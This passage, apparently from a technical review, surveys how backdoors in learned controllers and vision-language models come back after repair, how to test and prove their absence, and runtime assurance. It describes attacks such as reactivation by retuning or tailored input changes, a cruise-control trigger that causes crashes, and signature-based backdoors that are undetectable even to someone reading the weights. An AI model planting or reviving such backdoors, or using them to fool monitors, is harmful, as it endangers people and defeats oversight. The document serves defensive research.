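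The table gives results for ResNet-18, a common image network, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. Each figure is an average over the four attacks. The first two rows are the controls.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 84% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87% |
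| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92% |
| FST | 0.7% | 94% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98% |

The ASR before retuning barely predicted the ASR afterwards. FST, the feature-shift repair, started with the same ASR as the clean model and ended at 94%. FST and the pruning method ANP are the two repairs from the first section whose ASR rose to about 85% and 82% on average.

Some repairs held in particular cases. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, ANP kept the noise backdoor at 0.8% after retuning, below the clean model's 2.8%. After I-BAU, the patch backdoor returned to 100% on ResNet-18 but only to 18% on the larger ResNet-50. Published results therefore poorly predict how a repair will work on any one model, so an operator needs to test the controller that will go into service.

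### Return through the input alone

An attacker who can't change the weights may be able to get a similar effect by changing the input. In the query-based version of the test, Min and colleagues trained a small network to make a faint change tailored to each image, so that the repaired model would respond like its retuned copy. Across five repairs, this raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. The changes had little effect on images without the original trigger, or on clean models even when the trigger was present. The attack therefore seems to depend on something the repair left behind.

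The "query-based" attack requires more than query access. Preparing it takes a retuned copy of the model, so the attacker must have had the weights at some point. When Min and colleagues prepared the changes on a model repaired by one method and used them against models repaired by others, the average ASR was 32%. In their 2024 work on reactivation, Zhu and colleagues also developed attacks for someone who can see only the model's output scores, or who has to prepare the attack on substitute models. An attacker who owns one vehicle from a fleet may be able to extract its weights and prepare the stronger version.

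### How far a repair moves the weights

Min and colleagues explain the relapses by how far each repair moves the network from its backdoored state. They blended the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The blend is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. The attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the trigger worked, was measured at each point in between. For most repairs, the ASR had already risen above 20% when the blend contained slightly more of the backdoored model than of the repaired one. For the repair that used the true trigger, the ASR was still at or below 2% at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the blend.

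To illustrate this with a single weight, suppose it is 10 in the backdoored model and the backdoor works whenever it exceeds 8. One repair lowers the weight to 6 and another lowers it to 0. Both stop the attack, so an ASR test doesn't distinguish them. But blending the first repaired model equally with the backdoored model raises the weight to the threshold of 8, whereas the second repaired model reaches 8 only when the backdoored model's share is 80%. Retuning that raises the weight by 3 revives the backdoor after the first repair but not after the second. Real networks have millions of weights and curved boundaries, so distance along one straight line is only a rough guide to how easily a backdoor can return.

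*Path-Aware Minimization*, or PAM, is a repair that Min and colleagues built on this explanation. It uses the triggered images that BTI-DBF reconstructs, with their correct labels, together with clean images. At each step it computes

d = W₀ − W

W̃ = W + ρ · d / ‖d‖

W ← W − η · ∇L(W̃)

Here W holds the current weights, d points back towards the backdoored model, ρ is the length of the step in that direction, η is the learning rate and L is the error on the training images. PAM computes the gradient at W̃, a short step from W towards the backdoored model, and applies it to W. Once a repair has stopped the attack, the current model makes few mistakes on triggered images, so ordinary training has little left to correct. The model at W̃ still makes these mistakes, so its gradient keeps moving W away from the backdoor.

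The direction in which a method moves the weights matters. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at displaced weights, but it moves them in the direction that raises the error fastest. When Min and colleagues combined FT-SAM with BTI-DBF's images, retuning returned the ASR of all four backdoors to between 92% and 100%. With PAM, the average ASR on the same network rose from 2.24% to 4.55% after retuning. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% during the repair.

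PAM did less well in other tests. Retuning raised the ASR of the SSBA backdoor to 14.2% on ResNet-50 and to 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean models given the same retuning reached only 3.0% and 2.7%, so PAM had probably left some of the backdoor in place.

The result also depends on ρ. For the noise backdoor, the ASR after retuning was 33% with a ρ of 0.1 and 0.3% with a ρ of 0.9, but the higher value lowered accuracy by two points. Min and colleagues recommend choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a set floor, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, however, they used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. An operator who doesn't know which attack is present can't match ρ to the attack, and may get somewhat worse results.

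### What complete removal would require

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, define complete removal by comparison with a model that never had the backdoor. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 reactivation attacks.) If f_c is the clean model and f_u the repaired one, removal is complete when

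f_u(x) = f_c(x)

for clean and triggered inputs alike. This is a stricter requirement than a low ASR, because a repaired model that gives random wrong answers to triggered inputs would fail it.

To find out what kind of training could achieve this, they treat the network's history as three tasks learned in sequence: the normal task, the backdoor and the repair. Neural networks tend to forget an earlier task when a later one changes the same weights in a different direction. Forgetting is usually unwanted, but here the repairer wants the network to forget only the backdoor.

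Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ_c the weights after the normal task, and θ_b the weights after the backdoor. The backdoor then accounts for the change θ_b − θ_c, and normal learning for θ_c − θ₀. Using a linear approximation of how networks learn, Zhu, Wei and their co-authors derive two conditions for the gradient g that each repair example produces:

g is parallel to θ_b − θ_c

g is perpendicular to θ_c − θ₀

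Each repair image should make the backdoored model give the attacker's label, while a clean model would still classify it correctly. The first condition makes the repair act along the line on which the backdoor was learned, and the training labels make it act in the opposite direction. The second keeps the repair from disturbing normal performance. An image with the true trigger meets both conditions, which helps explain why repairs that use the true trigger last. An arbitrary image change that fools the backdoored model may also fool a clean one, in which case training on it corrects a weakness unrelated to the attacker.

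BI-BAU, the method that follows from these conditions, uses the model under repair as a stand-in for a clean model, which the repairer doesn't have. It searches for changes to images that cause the backdoored model, but not the stand-in, to misclassify them. It then trains the stand-in on the changed images with correct labels, while keeping the weights that matter most for clean images near their old values. As these two steps repeat, the stand-in should become a better substitute for a clean model.

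The table gives the ASR after retuning on CIFAR-10. Refool's trigger resembles a reflection in glass. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks.

| Attack | PAM | BI-BAU | Repair with the true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 58% | 4% | 0% |
| Refool | 83% | 12% | 71% |
| SIG | 70% | 34% | 0% |
| Narcissus | 73% | 21% | 3% |
| Average of ten attacks | 45% | 12% | 10% |

BI-BAU did much better than PAM where the backdoor overlaps with features that the network needs for its normal work. This case matters most for a controller whose trigger is a traffic situation or a place on the floor. But a relapse to 34% is still substantial, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 84%, which is too large a loss for many controllers. When the team designed attacks to increase the overlap, BI-BAU kept the ASR after retuning below 9% but lost almost 18 points of accuracy. The two conditions conflict in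 such cases because suppressing the backdoor also harms normal performance.

The version of BI-BAU used in the table doesn't need to know the attacker's label. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the patch returned to 55% after this version but stayed below 1% after a version that does need the label. Knowing what the attacker wanted the controller to do may therefore help even when the trigger is unknown, although the label made little difference to the average over all ten attacks.

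PAM's results for the patch are hard to reconcile. Its developers measured an attack success rate of 3.9% after retuning, while Zhu and colleagues measured 58% in their 2026 comparison. The teams started from different models, with 94% and 90% accuracy before repair, and each reported the better result for its own method. Until an independent group repeats both tests, an operator should assume that either team's method can fail on a new model.

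The 71% for Refool is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it follows a repair that used the true trigger. That repair may have left part of the backdoor in place, or any network may learn to respond to reflections this quickly. The 2026 paper reports that clean models generally resist retuning, but the comparison includes no clean model for Refool, so both explanations remain possible.

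### Looking for traces inside the network

Retuning reveals a trace by its effects. The backdoor existence coefficient, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the activity inside three networks instead: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). The tester first finds the neurons in A that respond most to the trigger. Then, for each layer, the tester shows triggered images to all three networks and calculates how similar these neurons' activity is in each pair of networks. The coefficient is

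average over layers of (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

where S_DA is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network, S_CA is the similarity between the clean and the backdoored network, and S_AA is the backdoored network's similarity to itself, which is 1. If a layer has S_CA = 0.3 and S_DA = 0.8 (invented figures), it contributes 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, so most of the backdoor's activity is still there. Subtracting S_CA is necessary because two networks trained for the same task resemble each other anyway.

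Computing the coefficient requires the trigger, a clean network and the unrepaired file, which operators should keep for this purpose. The coefficient also agrees poorly with retuning results. The BI-BAU comparison uses a rescaled version, in which a clean network scores 0.5 and lower values mean even less resemblance to the backdoored network. For the patch backdoor, a network repaired with ANP scored 0.62 and one repaired with SAU, a method related to I-BAU, scored 0.17. These scores suggest that SAU had removed the backdoor and ANP had not, but after retuning, the ASR was 4% with ANP and 97% with SAU. The scores and the retuning results may come from separate repair runs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Averaging over layers can also hide a strong trace in one of them. The coefficient may help a repairer find where a backdoor remains, but it is not a substitute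 for retuning.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of backdoors in the weights of models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. A company typically downloads such a model and has someone fine-tune a small part of it. Subtracting the downloaded weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the update, ΔW, which a singular value decomposition splits into directions. When the team compared the strongest directions of a backdoored update with those of a clean one, most were within 30 degrees of the clean directions, but one was more than 70 degrees away. They found the same pattern in all six attacks they tried.

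Removing the odd direction brought the ASR to zero. Keeping only that direction produced a weak attack, so the backdoor also relies on what the model learned for its normal task. The team then measured how much of the odd direction survived other repairs:

share retained = Σ ‖ΔW′ᵀ D‖² / Σ ‖ΔWᵀ D‖²

The columns of D are the odd directions, ΔW′ is the update after the repair, and the sums run over the layers. Clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP all retained at least 93%. Yet Fine-Pruning cut the patch's ASR on one captioning model from 99% to 0.6%. The repair seems to have stopped the attack while hardly changing the part of the weights that encoded it.

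OrthoPurify, the repair that Yang and colleagues propose, subtracts the odd directions:

W_new = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

To tell odd directions from normal ones without a clean fine-tuned model, the repairer makes a rough one by fine-tuning the downloaded weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. OrthoPurify retained at most 17% of the odd directions, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. It also withstood an attacker who trained the backdoor to stay close to the normal directions, once the repairer lowered the angle at which a direction counts as odd from 50 to 20 degrees.

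The robot models in the section on control policies are similar enough for OrthoPurify to be worth trying, but it relies on the downloaded weights being clean. If the backdoor was already in the download, as in the INFUSE attack, subtracting those weights removes it from ΔW and leaves nothing unusual to find. It is also unknown how low the retained share must be to prevent a relapse, so a controller repaired this way needs a retuning test too.

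### Whether an attacker needs the old backdoor

A latent backdoor with a simple trigger may give an attacker very little advantage, because someone who can retrain a deployed controller can also plant a new backdoor in it. With the patch trigger, five triggered images revived the backdoor in most repaired models, but ten were enough to raise the ASR of a clean model considerably. An attacker who can slip five images into the training data can probably slip in ten.

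The objection assumes that the attacker retrains the network, but the owner often does. Suppose the warehouse robot's supplier updates the repaired network using a year of driving logs. If the logs start before the repair, they contain runs where the robot stopped short of its charger, and the network will learn from them as though they were correct. A few such runs might bring the stopping attack back without anyone intending it. The operator can remove failed runs from the logs, but only if someone recognises them as failures.

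Some backdoors return without any triggered examples. The hidden backdoors in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* came back when the owner fine-tuned the model on clean data, without the attacker doing anything further. The paper also mentions backdoors that return when the owner deletes particular training data at the attacker's request. Neither kind of update would give a clean model a backdoor, so the return is due to the old backdoor.

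Customers may also fine-tune a controller on data that the supplier who repaired it never sees. An attacker who works through the input doesn't need to change the deployed weights. The objection is therefore strongest for a controller that nobody will update and whose weights no outsider can obtain. Few vehicle or robot controllers stay that way for their whole working life. Even for those that do, a fast relapse is a sign that slightly altered triggers may still work.

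### A pass criterion

A controller should pass if its backdoor returns no faster under retuning than a clean controller of the same design would learn it. Requiring no return would be too strict, because clean models also learn a little from the triggered examples. A fixed limit, such as an ASR of 5% after retuning, would suit some triggers and not others, since the clean model in the first table would have failed it for the noise pattern.

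For the warehouse robot, the tester could train 19 clean networks on data from the geometric controller, which takes little compute at this size. Each should go through the same repair as the suspect network, because a repair can change how quickly a network learns. The tester then retunes copies of all 20 networks on the same mixture of normal docking runs and a few runs that end in the attacker's stop. The mixture should be counted in whole runs, because at 0.2 seconds per step a single one-minute stop would otherwise count as 300 triggered examples. Each copy then makes perhaps 1,000 trips to the charger, and the tester counts the failures.

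If the repaired network is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the most failures, ignoring ties. The tester can therefore reject the repair if it does, and will wrongly reject a sound repair about 5% of the time. Passing a faulty repair is more dangerous, and this will happen if there are too few triggered runs to make any network relapse. To catch this, the tester should include a copy of the backdoored network repaired just enough to stop the attack. If that copy doesn't relapse faster than the clean networks, the test used too few triggered runs to be useful.

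In a second round, the tester should update copies of the repaired network and the clean ones without using any triggered runs, then repeat the triggered trials. The update should be the one the operator actually plans, including any deletion of training data. The planned data contain no attack to learn from, so any clear rise in failures that doesn't also appear in the clean networks is evidence against the repair. The operator should repeat this round before every later update.

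If the controller is large and camera-driven, training even one clean version for comparison may cost too much. The tester could instead compare how quickly the repaired controller relearns the old trigger with how quickly it learns several new triggers of a similar kind, using the same number of examples for each. The tester should use several because the old trigger might simply be easier to learn than a particular new one. None of the studies above tried this comparison. If the controller relearns the old trigger faster than it learns any of the new ones, it should be repaired again or trained from scratch, even if it completed every earlier trial without a failure.

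## Proving a bound on what any trigger can do

Repeated trials and retuning both depend on which triggers the tester picks. A proof can cover every trigger in a defined set, including those that nobody has thought of. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, describes the usual form of such a statement about a network f:

for every input x: if x meets condition A, then f(x) meets condition B

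For the warehouse robot, A could be "any position on the floor, any heading and any goal", and B could be a limit on wheel speed. Such a proof involves no sampling, so it needs no confidence level. But someone has to define A exactly, and the proof doesn't cover triggers outside it.

### Ruling out a small patch

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) worked with classifiers of handwritten digits. Their set of triggers contains every 3 by 3 pixel patch, in any shades of grey, at any position in a 28 by 28 image. The attacker must use the same patch in the same place on every image. They aimed to show that no patch in the set reaches a chosen ASR, θ, such as 90%.

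The method draws K images at random and tries to prove that no single patch works on all of them. For each of the 676 possible positions, it lets the nine patch pixels take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the rest of the image fixed, and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs. This technique, called abstract interpretation, gives ranges that are certain to contain the true values but may be too wide.

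Suppose the attacker's label can score at most 1.0 on one of the images, while another label scores at least 1.5 (invented figures). No patch at that position can fool the network on that image, so the method moves on to the next position. If the ranges don't rule out a position, a solver checks whether one set of nine pixel values could satisfy the conditions for all K images together. A solution may exist only because the ranges are too wide, so the method tries the solution on the real network and, if the solution fails, searches for a patch that works. If the method finds neither a proof nor a patch, the result is "unknown".

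A statistical step extends this to images outside the sample. A patch that works with probability θ works on all K random images with probability at least θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59, so if such a patch existed, at most 41% of random sets of five images could be safe. The tester keeps drawing sets until it is clear whether the share of provably safe ones exceeds 41%. In one example, with error rates of 1%, this took 95 sets for the first label. Because the sets are sampled, the result has a small chance of being wrong, even though each set has a proof.

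Pham and Sun ran the proof step on 51 networks trained on clean data, with ten possible target labels each. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The largest had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million parameters going by the layer sizes, and took about four hours per label. Using 100 fixed images, they proved 455 of the 510 network-label combinations safe. The proof only rules out a patch that works on all 100 images, so a patch that works on 99 of them could still exist.

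They ran the full procedure on only six small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. With θ = 0.8, it needed more sets, and many runs reached their time limit of two or ten hours. In one network with no planted backdoor, it found patches that worked at least 80% of the time for two labels.

An operator with a limit of one failure in 5,000 needs a much stronger guarantee than this. For θ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and K = 5, θᴷ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and no feasible number of sets could rule out such a patch. With K = 1, the tester would have to prove that more than 99.98% of individual images resist every possible patch. Pham and Sun expect such a proof to fail, because changing a few pixels is often enough to fool a network on one image. Their procedure can rule out a backdoor that works nearly every time, but not one that works a few per cent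 of the time, which a repair may leave behind.

The set also leaves out triggers that differ from image to image, such as those from the generator described in the section on measurement. Triggers that cover the whole image are also hard to bound, because the ranges become too wide to prove anything.

### How hard the general question is

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains why scanning for every trigger is harder than checking robustness. A robustness checker looks for a small change that alters one image's label, while a backdoor scanner has to find one trigger that works on every image, so it must check each candidate against all images. For networks with ReLU neurons, which output max(0, input), and triggers made from a finite set of values, Wurm proves that the scanning problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above robustness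 checking in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, no method can always solve the problem with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to scan.

Wurm also gives a possible reason for some false alarms in trigger reconstruction. Most reconstruction methods let pixel values vary continuously. Wurm constructs a network that has no trigger made of zeros and ones but gives the target label when the input is ½. If real triggers can contain only zeros and ones, a continuous search will wrongly flag this network.

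For a latent backdoor, the operator would like a proof that no small change to the weights can bring it back. When only the inputs are unknown, each neuron adds up constant multiples of unknowns. When the weights can vary too, neurons multiply one unknown by another, and verifiers built on linear constraints no longer work without modification. Wurm proves that the problem is then hard even for networks without activation functions, for which the usual verification problems are easy. It remains hard when only tiny weight changes are allowed. The proof needs networks that use some weights in two places, as image networks commonly do. Wurm ranks provable repair, where someone patches a network without invalidating the rest of its safety case, one level harder still. For now, the retuning test seems to be the only practical check for a latent backdoor.

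### Following the robot around the loop

A limit on each output doesn't show where a controller will take the machine. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states R₀ and calculates a set R₁ that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then calculates R₂ from R₁, and so on:

R(k+1) contains F(x) for every x in R(k)

F is one step of the closed loop, in which the network reads the state, the motors respond and the robot moves. Applying F repeatedly to the starting set R₀ gives the set of states the robot can reach after each step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run that starts in R₀ can become unsafe during the steps covered, whether or not it meets a trigger. The exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so the analyst encloses them in simpler, slightly larger shapes. If one of these shapes overlaps an unsafe state, the overlap may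 be due only to the extra space, so the analyst splits R₀ into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation.

The warehouse robot is simple enough to work through by hand if it drives straight at the charging point. According to Younesi and colleagues, the geometric controller sets the forward speed to 0.2 times the distance to the goal, per second, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. With the second network's multiplier m, a distance d becomes

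d′ = d − 0.2 · 0.2 · m · d = (1 − 0.04 · m) · d

With m = 1, the distance shrinks by 4% per step. The neural network only imitates this rule, so suppose a verifier has proved that its speed always stays within 1 cm/s of the geometric controller's. In centimetres, the upper bound b on the distance then follows

b′ = 0.96 · b + 0.2

For any starting distance up to 100 cm, the bound on the robot's distance from the charging point falls below 6 cm after 112 steps, or about 22 seconds, and levels off at 5 cm. This proves that the robot gets within 6 cm from every starting distance in that range, including untested ones.

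For the controller with the stopping attack, the proof fails at the edge of the trigger square. At 10 cm from the charging point, the speed should be 2 cm/s, but the attack makes it zero, so the verifier cannot prove the 1 cm/s limit. The analyst can also use the place where the proof fails to locate the trigger.

A full check has to cover all five inputs. A verifier can bound the output over every cell of the first section's grid of 5.8 million points, including the space between points where a narrow trigger could hide. Assuming 10 milliseconds per cell, this would take 16 hours on one processor core. It could take much longer, because some bounds will be too wide and those cells will need splitting, and halving a cell along all five inputs produces 32 smaller ones. For a goal 4 metres away, turning the robot by 10 degrees, the width of one cell, changes its sideways error by about 70 cm,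 so even a clean controller's commands vary widely within a cell. Bounding the difference between the network and the geometric controller should work better than bounding each separately.

Younesi and colleagues did not attempt verification, but the robot's network is probably small enough for it. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit for verifying the absence of backdoors at roughly ten million parameters, a hundred times the size of this controller. Above that, verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too wide to be useful. This limit excludes modern image networks and the vision-language models that many robot arms now run on.

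More computing power alone would not solve the problem for cameras. "Any 96 by 96 pixel image" is a poor input condition because almost all such images are noise that no camera would record, so the network's response to them hardly matters. The analyst needs a formula for the images the camera could produce from each position, in any lighting and with any object in view. If the trigger is a blue mug, the formula has to cover images that contain one. For closed-loop analysis, it also has to predict how the image changes after each movement.

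A proof applies only to the file the verifier checked. The survey describes attacks in which a compromised compiler adds a backdoor while translating a clean model into the code that runs on the machine. The operator therefore also needs a reason to trust the compiler.

### The worst-case gain of a cruise controller

For simpler controllers, engineers can calculate the worst effect of any disturbance without dividing the inputs into cells. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in two types of controller common in cars. A PID controller adds up the current error, its running total and its rate of change, each multiplied by a constant. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies a list of errors by a constant matrix. Neither is a neural network, but engineers can tune the constants on recorded driving data, which an attacker may have tampered with.

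In the cruise-control attack, the backdoored car follows traffic normally but overreacts to one particular rhythm of braking and accelerating. The attacker drives the car two ahead of it and produces that rhythm. The car in between, which has an ordinary cruise controller, copies the rhythm, and the backdoored car runs into it. The attacker drives away undamaged. The simulations covered speeds of 72, 88 and 104 km/h and gaps of 15 and 20 metres.

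| Controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes, clean controller | Crashes, backdoored controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5–3.0 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5–5.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5–3.0 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
| LQR | 3.5–5.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

In one of the LQR crashes, the attacker braked, accelerated at 5.5 seconds and braked again at 11. The victim reacted late both times, braking until 7 seconds and speeding up until 12, when it was too close to the car in front to stop. It hit that car at a relative speed of 19 km/h. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacker's acceleration didn't change the number of crashes, and with errors of up to 1 m/s², about 60% of the crashes still happened.

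For lane keeping, the trigger was a series of patches on the road that made the lane's centre appear to move from side to side. Burbano and colleagues set the disturbance just strong enough for a clean car to touch the lane marking. The backdoored PID car crossed the marking by 62% of its own width, or about 1.3 metres, and the LQR car crossed it by 43% of its width. In a small cruise-control test with real robot cars, the backdoored controller crashed in half the trials when the attacker varied its speed by 0.25 m/s and in all of them at 0.5 and 0.75 m/s, while the clean controller never crashed.

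Burbano and colleagues then checked whether an automated search would find the problem. Acero, a tool that looks for dangerous driving manoeuvres, controlled the attacker's car for 30 runs per controller, more than 15 hours each. It found one crash for the PID controller and none for the LQR. At every step, Acero chose the action that brought the victim closest to a collision. The real attack first has to let the gap grow, so a search that looks only one step ahead tends to reject it.

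A calculation can find this weakness without searching through manoeuvres. Near a steady driving state, a linear model describes the car well:

x(k+1) = A · x(k) + B · u(k) + D · d(k)

Here x is the car's state, u is the controller's command and d is the outside disturbance, such as the speed changes of the car in front. Once the controller's rule replaces u, the model gives a matrix G(ω) for each frequency ω, which converts a disturbance at that frequency into the car's response. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency:

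‖G‖∞ = maximum over ω of σ_max(G(ω))

where σ_max, the largest singular value, is the most that G(ω) can magnify any disturbance at that frequency. Every disturbance is a sum of sine waves, so this one number limits the response to all of them:

√(Σ |y(k)|²) ≤ ‖G‖∞ · √(Σ |d(k)|²)

where y is the response, starting from the steady state. For a linear controller, this is the kind of statement the operator wants, because it covers every trigger signal of a given size. The frequency of the peak also shows which rhythm is most dangerous. Someone approving the cruise controller could do this calculation with a model of the car and the controller's constants, without suspecting any particular manoeuvre.

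Engineers usually give the norm in decibels, and a norm of x dB means an amplification of 10^(x/20). The next table shows the norms of the backdoored controllers and the effect of regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large values during tuning. Burbano and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the lowest norm they reached.

| Function | Controller | Norm without regularisation | Norm with regularisation |
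|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | PID | 3.3 dB (1.5 times) | 0.93 dB (1.1 times) |
| Cruise control | LQR | 14.31 dB (5.2 times) | 14.31 dB (5.2 times) |
| Lane keeping | PID | 7.96 dB (2.5 times) | 3.67 dB (1.5 times) |
| Lane keeping | LQR | 5.44 dB (1.9 times) | 0 dB (1.0 times) |

Regularisation helped in three cases but did not help the LQR cruise controller. In PID tuning, the penalty acts directly on the controller's constants and pushes them towards zero as it grows. A car with all its constants at zero would not react to traffic, so the penalty can't be made arbitrarily large. In LQR tuning, the penalty acts on an intermediate quantity. However large it gets, the result only approaches the controller an engineer would design from an ordinary least-squares model of the same tampered data, and that controller can still have a sharp resonance.

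A low norm also does not guarantee a low crash rate. The PID cruise controller amplified disturbances by a factor of only 1.5 at worst, yet crashed in every run with strong manoeuvres. The operator has to derive the acceptable norm from the gap between cars and the expected disturbances.

Burbano and colleagues propose a second defence for LQR controllers, which comes with a guarantee. It looks for the best controller that satisfies

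‖G‖∞ < γ for every data set within ε of the recorded one

where γ is the limit the engineer chooses, and "within ε" means that no recorded number differs by more than ε. This amounts to infinitely many conditions, but a result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, turns them into a single one that standard software can handle. In simulation, the resulting controller responded almost like a clean one at every frequency.

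The guarantee holds only if the attacker changed no number by more than ε. The engineer has to choose ε without knowing what the attacker did. A larger ε protects against more tampering but leaves fewer acceptable controllers, and perhaps none. The guarantee also relies on the linear model, which becomes inaccurate when brakes reach their limit or speeds change a lot.

For a neural network, the same calculation is valid only near one state. The warehouse robot's m is close to 1 almost everywhere outside the trigger square, so an analysis at any of those points would show no problem.

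### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that someone who trains a model for others can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Their main construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The network checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the network does what the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. The trigger is different for every input, so Pham and Sun's method doesn't cover it either.

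*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) sets out what these proofs assume. If the tester can only run the model, the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography also depends on them. If the tester can also read the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. In one of those constructions, an attacker without the backdoor can do better than one who uses it.

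Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deeper networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights can barely distinguish their backdoored model from an honest one. This requires three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers that reduces the number of inputs, and training doesn't change it.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
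- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input hardly changes the output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without z can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. An attacker could use z to hide something, for instance by making a monitor give nearly the same output for a blocked aisle as for an empty one. Knowing z does not by itself let the attacker choose the robot's action.

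Whether these theorems apply depends on the controller. The warehouse network fails the first condition because its first layer is trained and expands five inputs to 128 values. If the operator rounded positions to the nearest centimetre and headings to the nearest degree, the inputs would also be too small to hold a signature. On a floor 4 metres square, they would carry about 43 bits, and common signature schemes need several hundred. A signature would fit in the racing car's camera image, which holds more than 200,000 bits at 8 bits per number.

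The attacker also needs control over how the model is built. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, dishonest training differs from honest training only in how it generates the random first layer. An operator who generates that layer independently therefore blocks this attack, even if an outside company does the rest of the training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that a defender can remove backdoors without detecting them if the correct answers follow certain patterns. This assumption is about the task, which the attacker can't change.

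The idea is easiest to see when the correct output is a linear function f of the input, with f(0) = 0. Then, for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The operator picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the results. The model never receives x itself. If r varies widely enough, both inputs look random, so a trigger hidden in x has almost no effect. The operator can repeat this with several values of r and take the median, so an occasional wrong answer doesn't matter.

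The warehouse robot's task would allow something similar, because the geometric controller uses only the heading and the difference between goal and position. Moving both points by the same amount leaves the correct command unchanged, so the operator could add the same random shift to both before the network reads them. When the robot reached the charger, the network would usually receive a position elsewhere on the floor, and m would stay near 1.

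The trigger square covers about 0.25% of the floor. If the operator took the median of nine shifted commands for each wheel, the attack would need at least five of the nine positions to land in the square. If the shifts were independent and spread evenly over the floor, the probability of this would be about 10⁻¹¹ per step, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ over a 112-step docking run. The earlier limit for a trigger at every charging stop was 8 × 10⁻⁸.

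This design is untested, and it assumes the network is accurate across the rest of the floor. It also wouldn't stop a trigger that the shift leaves unchanged, such as a particular heading or a particular distance to the goal. Rotating the whole scene by a random angle would deal with the heading but not the distance. An operator who has the geometric controller could run that instead, so the method is most useful when someone knows the pattern but not the full formula.

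Steering from camera images has no known pattern of this kind. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines defences that check each input as the model runs, without assuming that the correct output varies smoothly with the input. Such a defence is generally possible in principle, but it can require an infeasible amount of computation. One exception is small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, for which defending the model takes less computation than learning it from scratch.

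## Limiting the harm and deciding whether to accept the controller

No test or proof can yet remove every doubt about a repaired controller, so an operator who uses one also has to limit the damage it can do when it fails. This is usually done with runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control of the machine to a simple, verified controller when the learned one is about to cause an unsafe state. Deciding whether to accept the learned controller is easier once the operator knows how far to trust this protection.

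### How runtime assurance works

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between an unverified controller that normally drives the machine and a verified fallback controller. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The fallback has to keep the machine stable and safe, but *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows it to perform worse than the unverified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. This suits a controller with a suspected backdoor, because the operator doesn't need to know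 the trigger.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written with unmanned aircraft in mind, describes the parts in more detail. An input manager checks the incoming data. A safety monitor compares the controller's commands or the machine's behaviour with a threshold, and a switch brings in the fallback when they exceed it. One of its examples is the system on US Air Force F-16s that takes over from the pilot, who is the unverified controller in this case, just before the aircraft would hit the ground.

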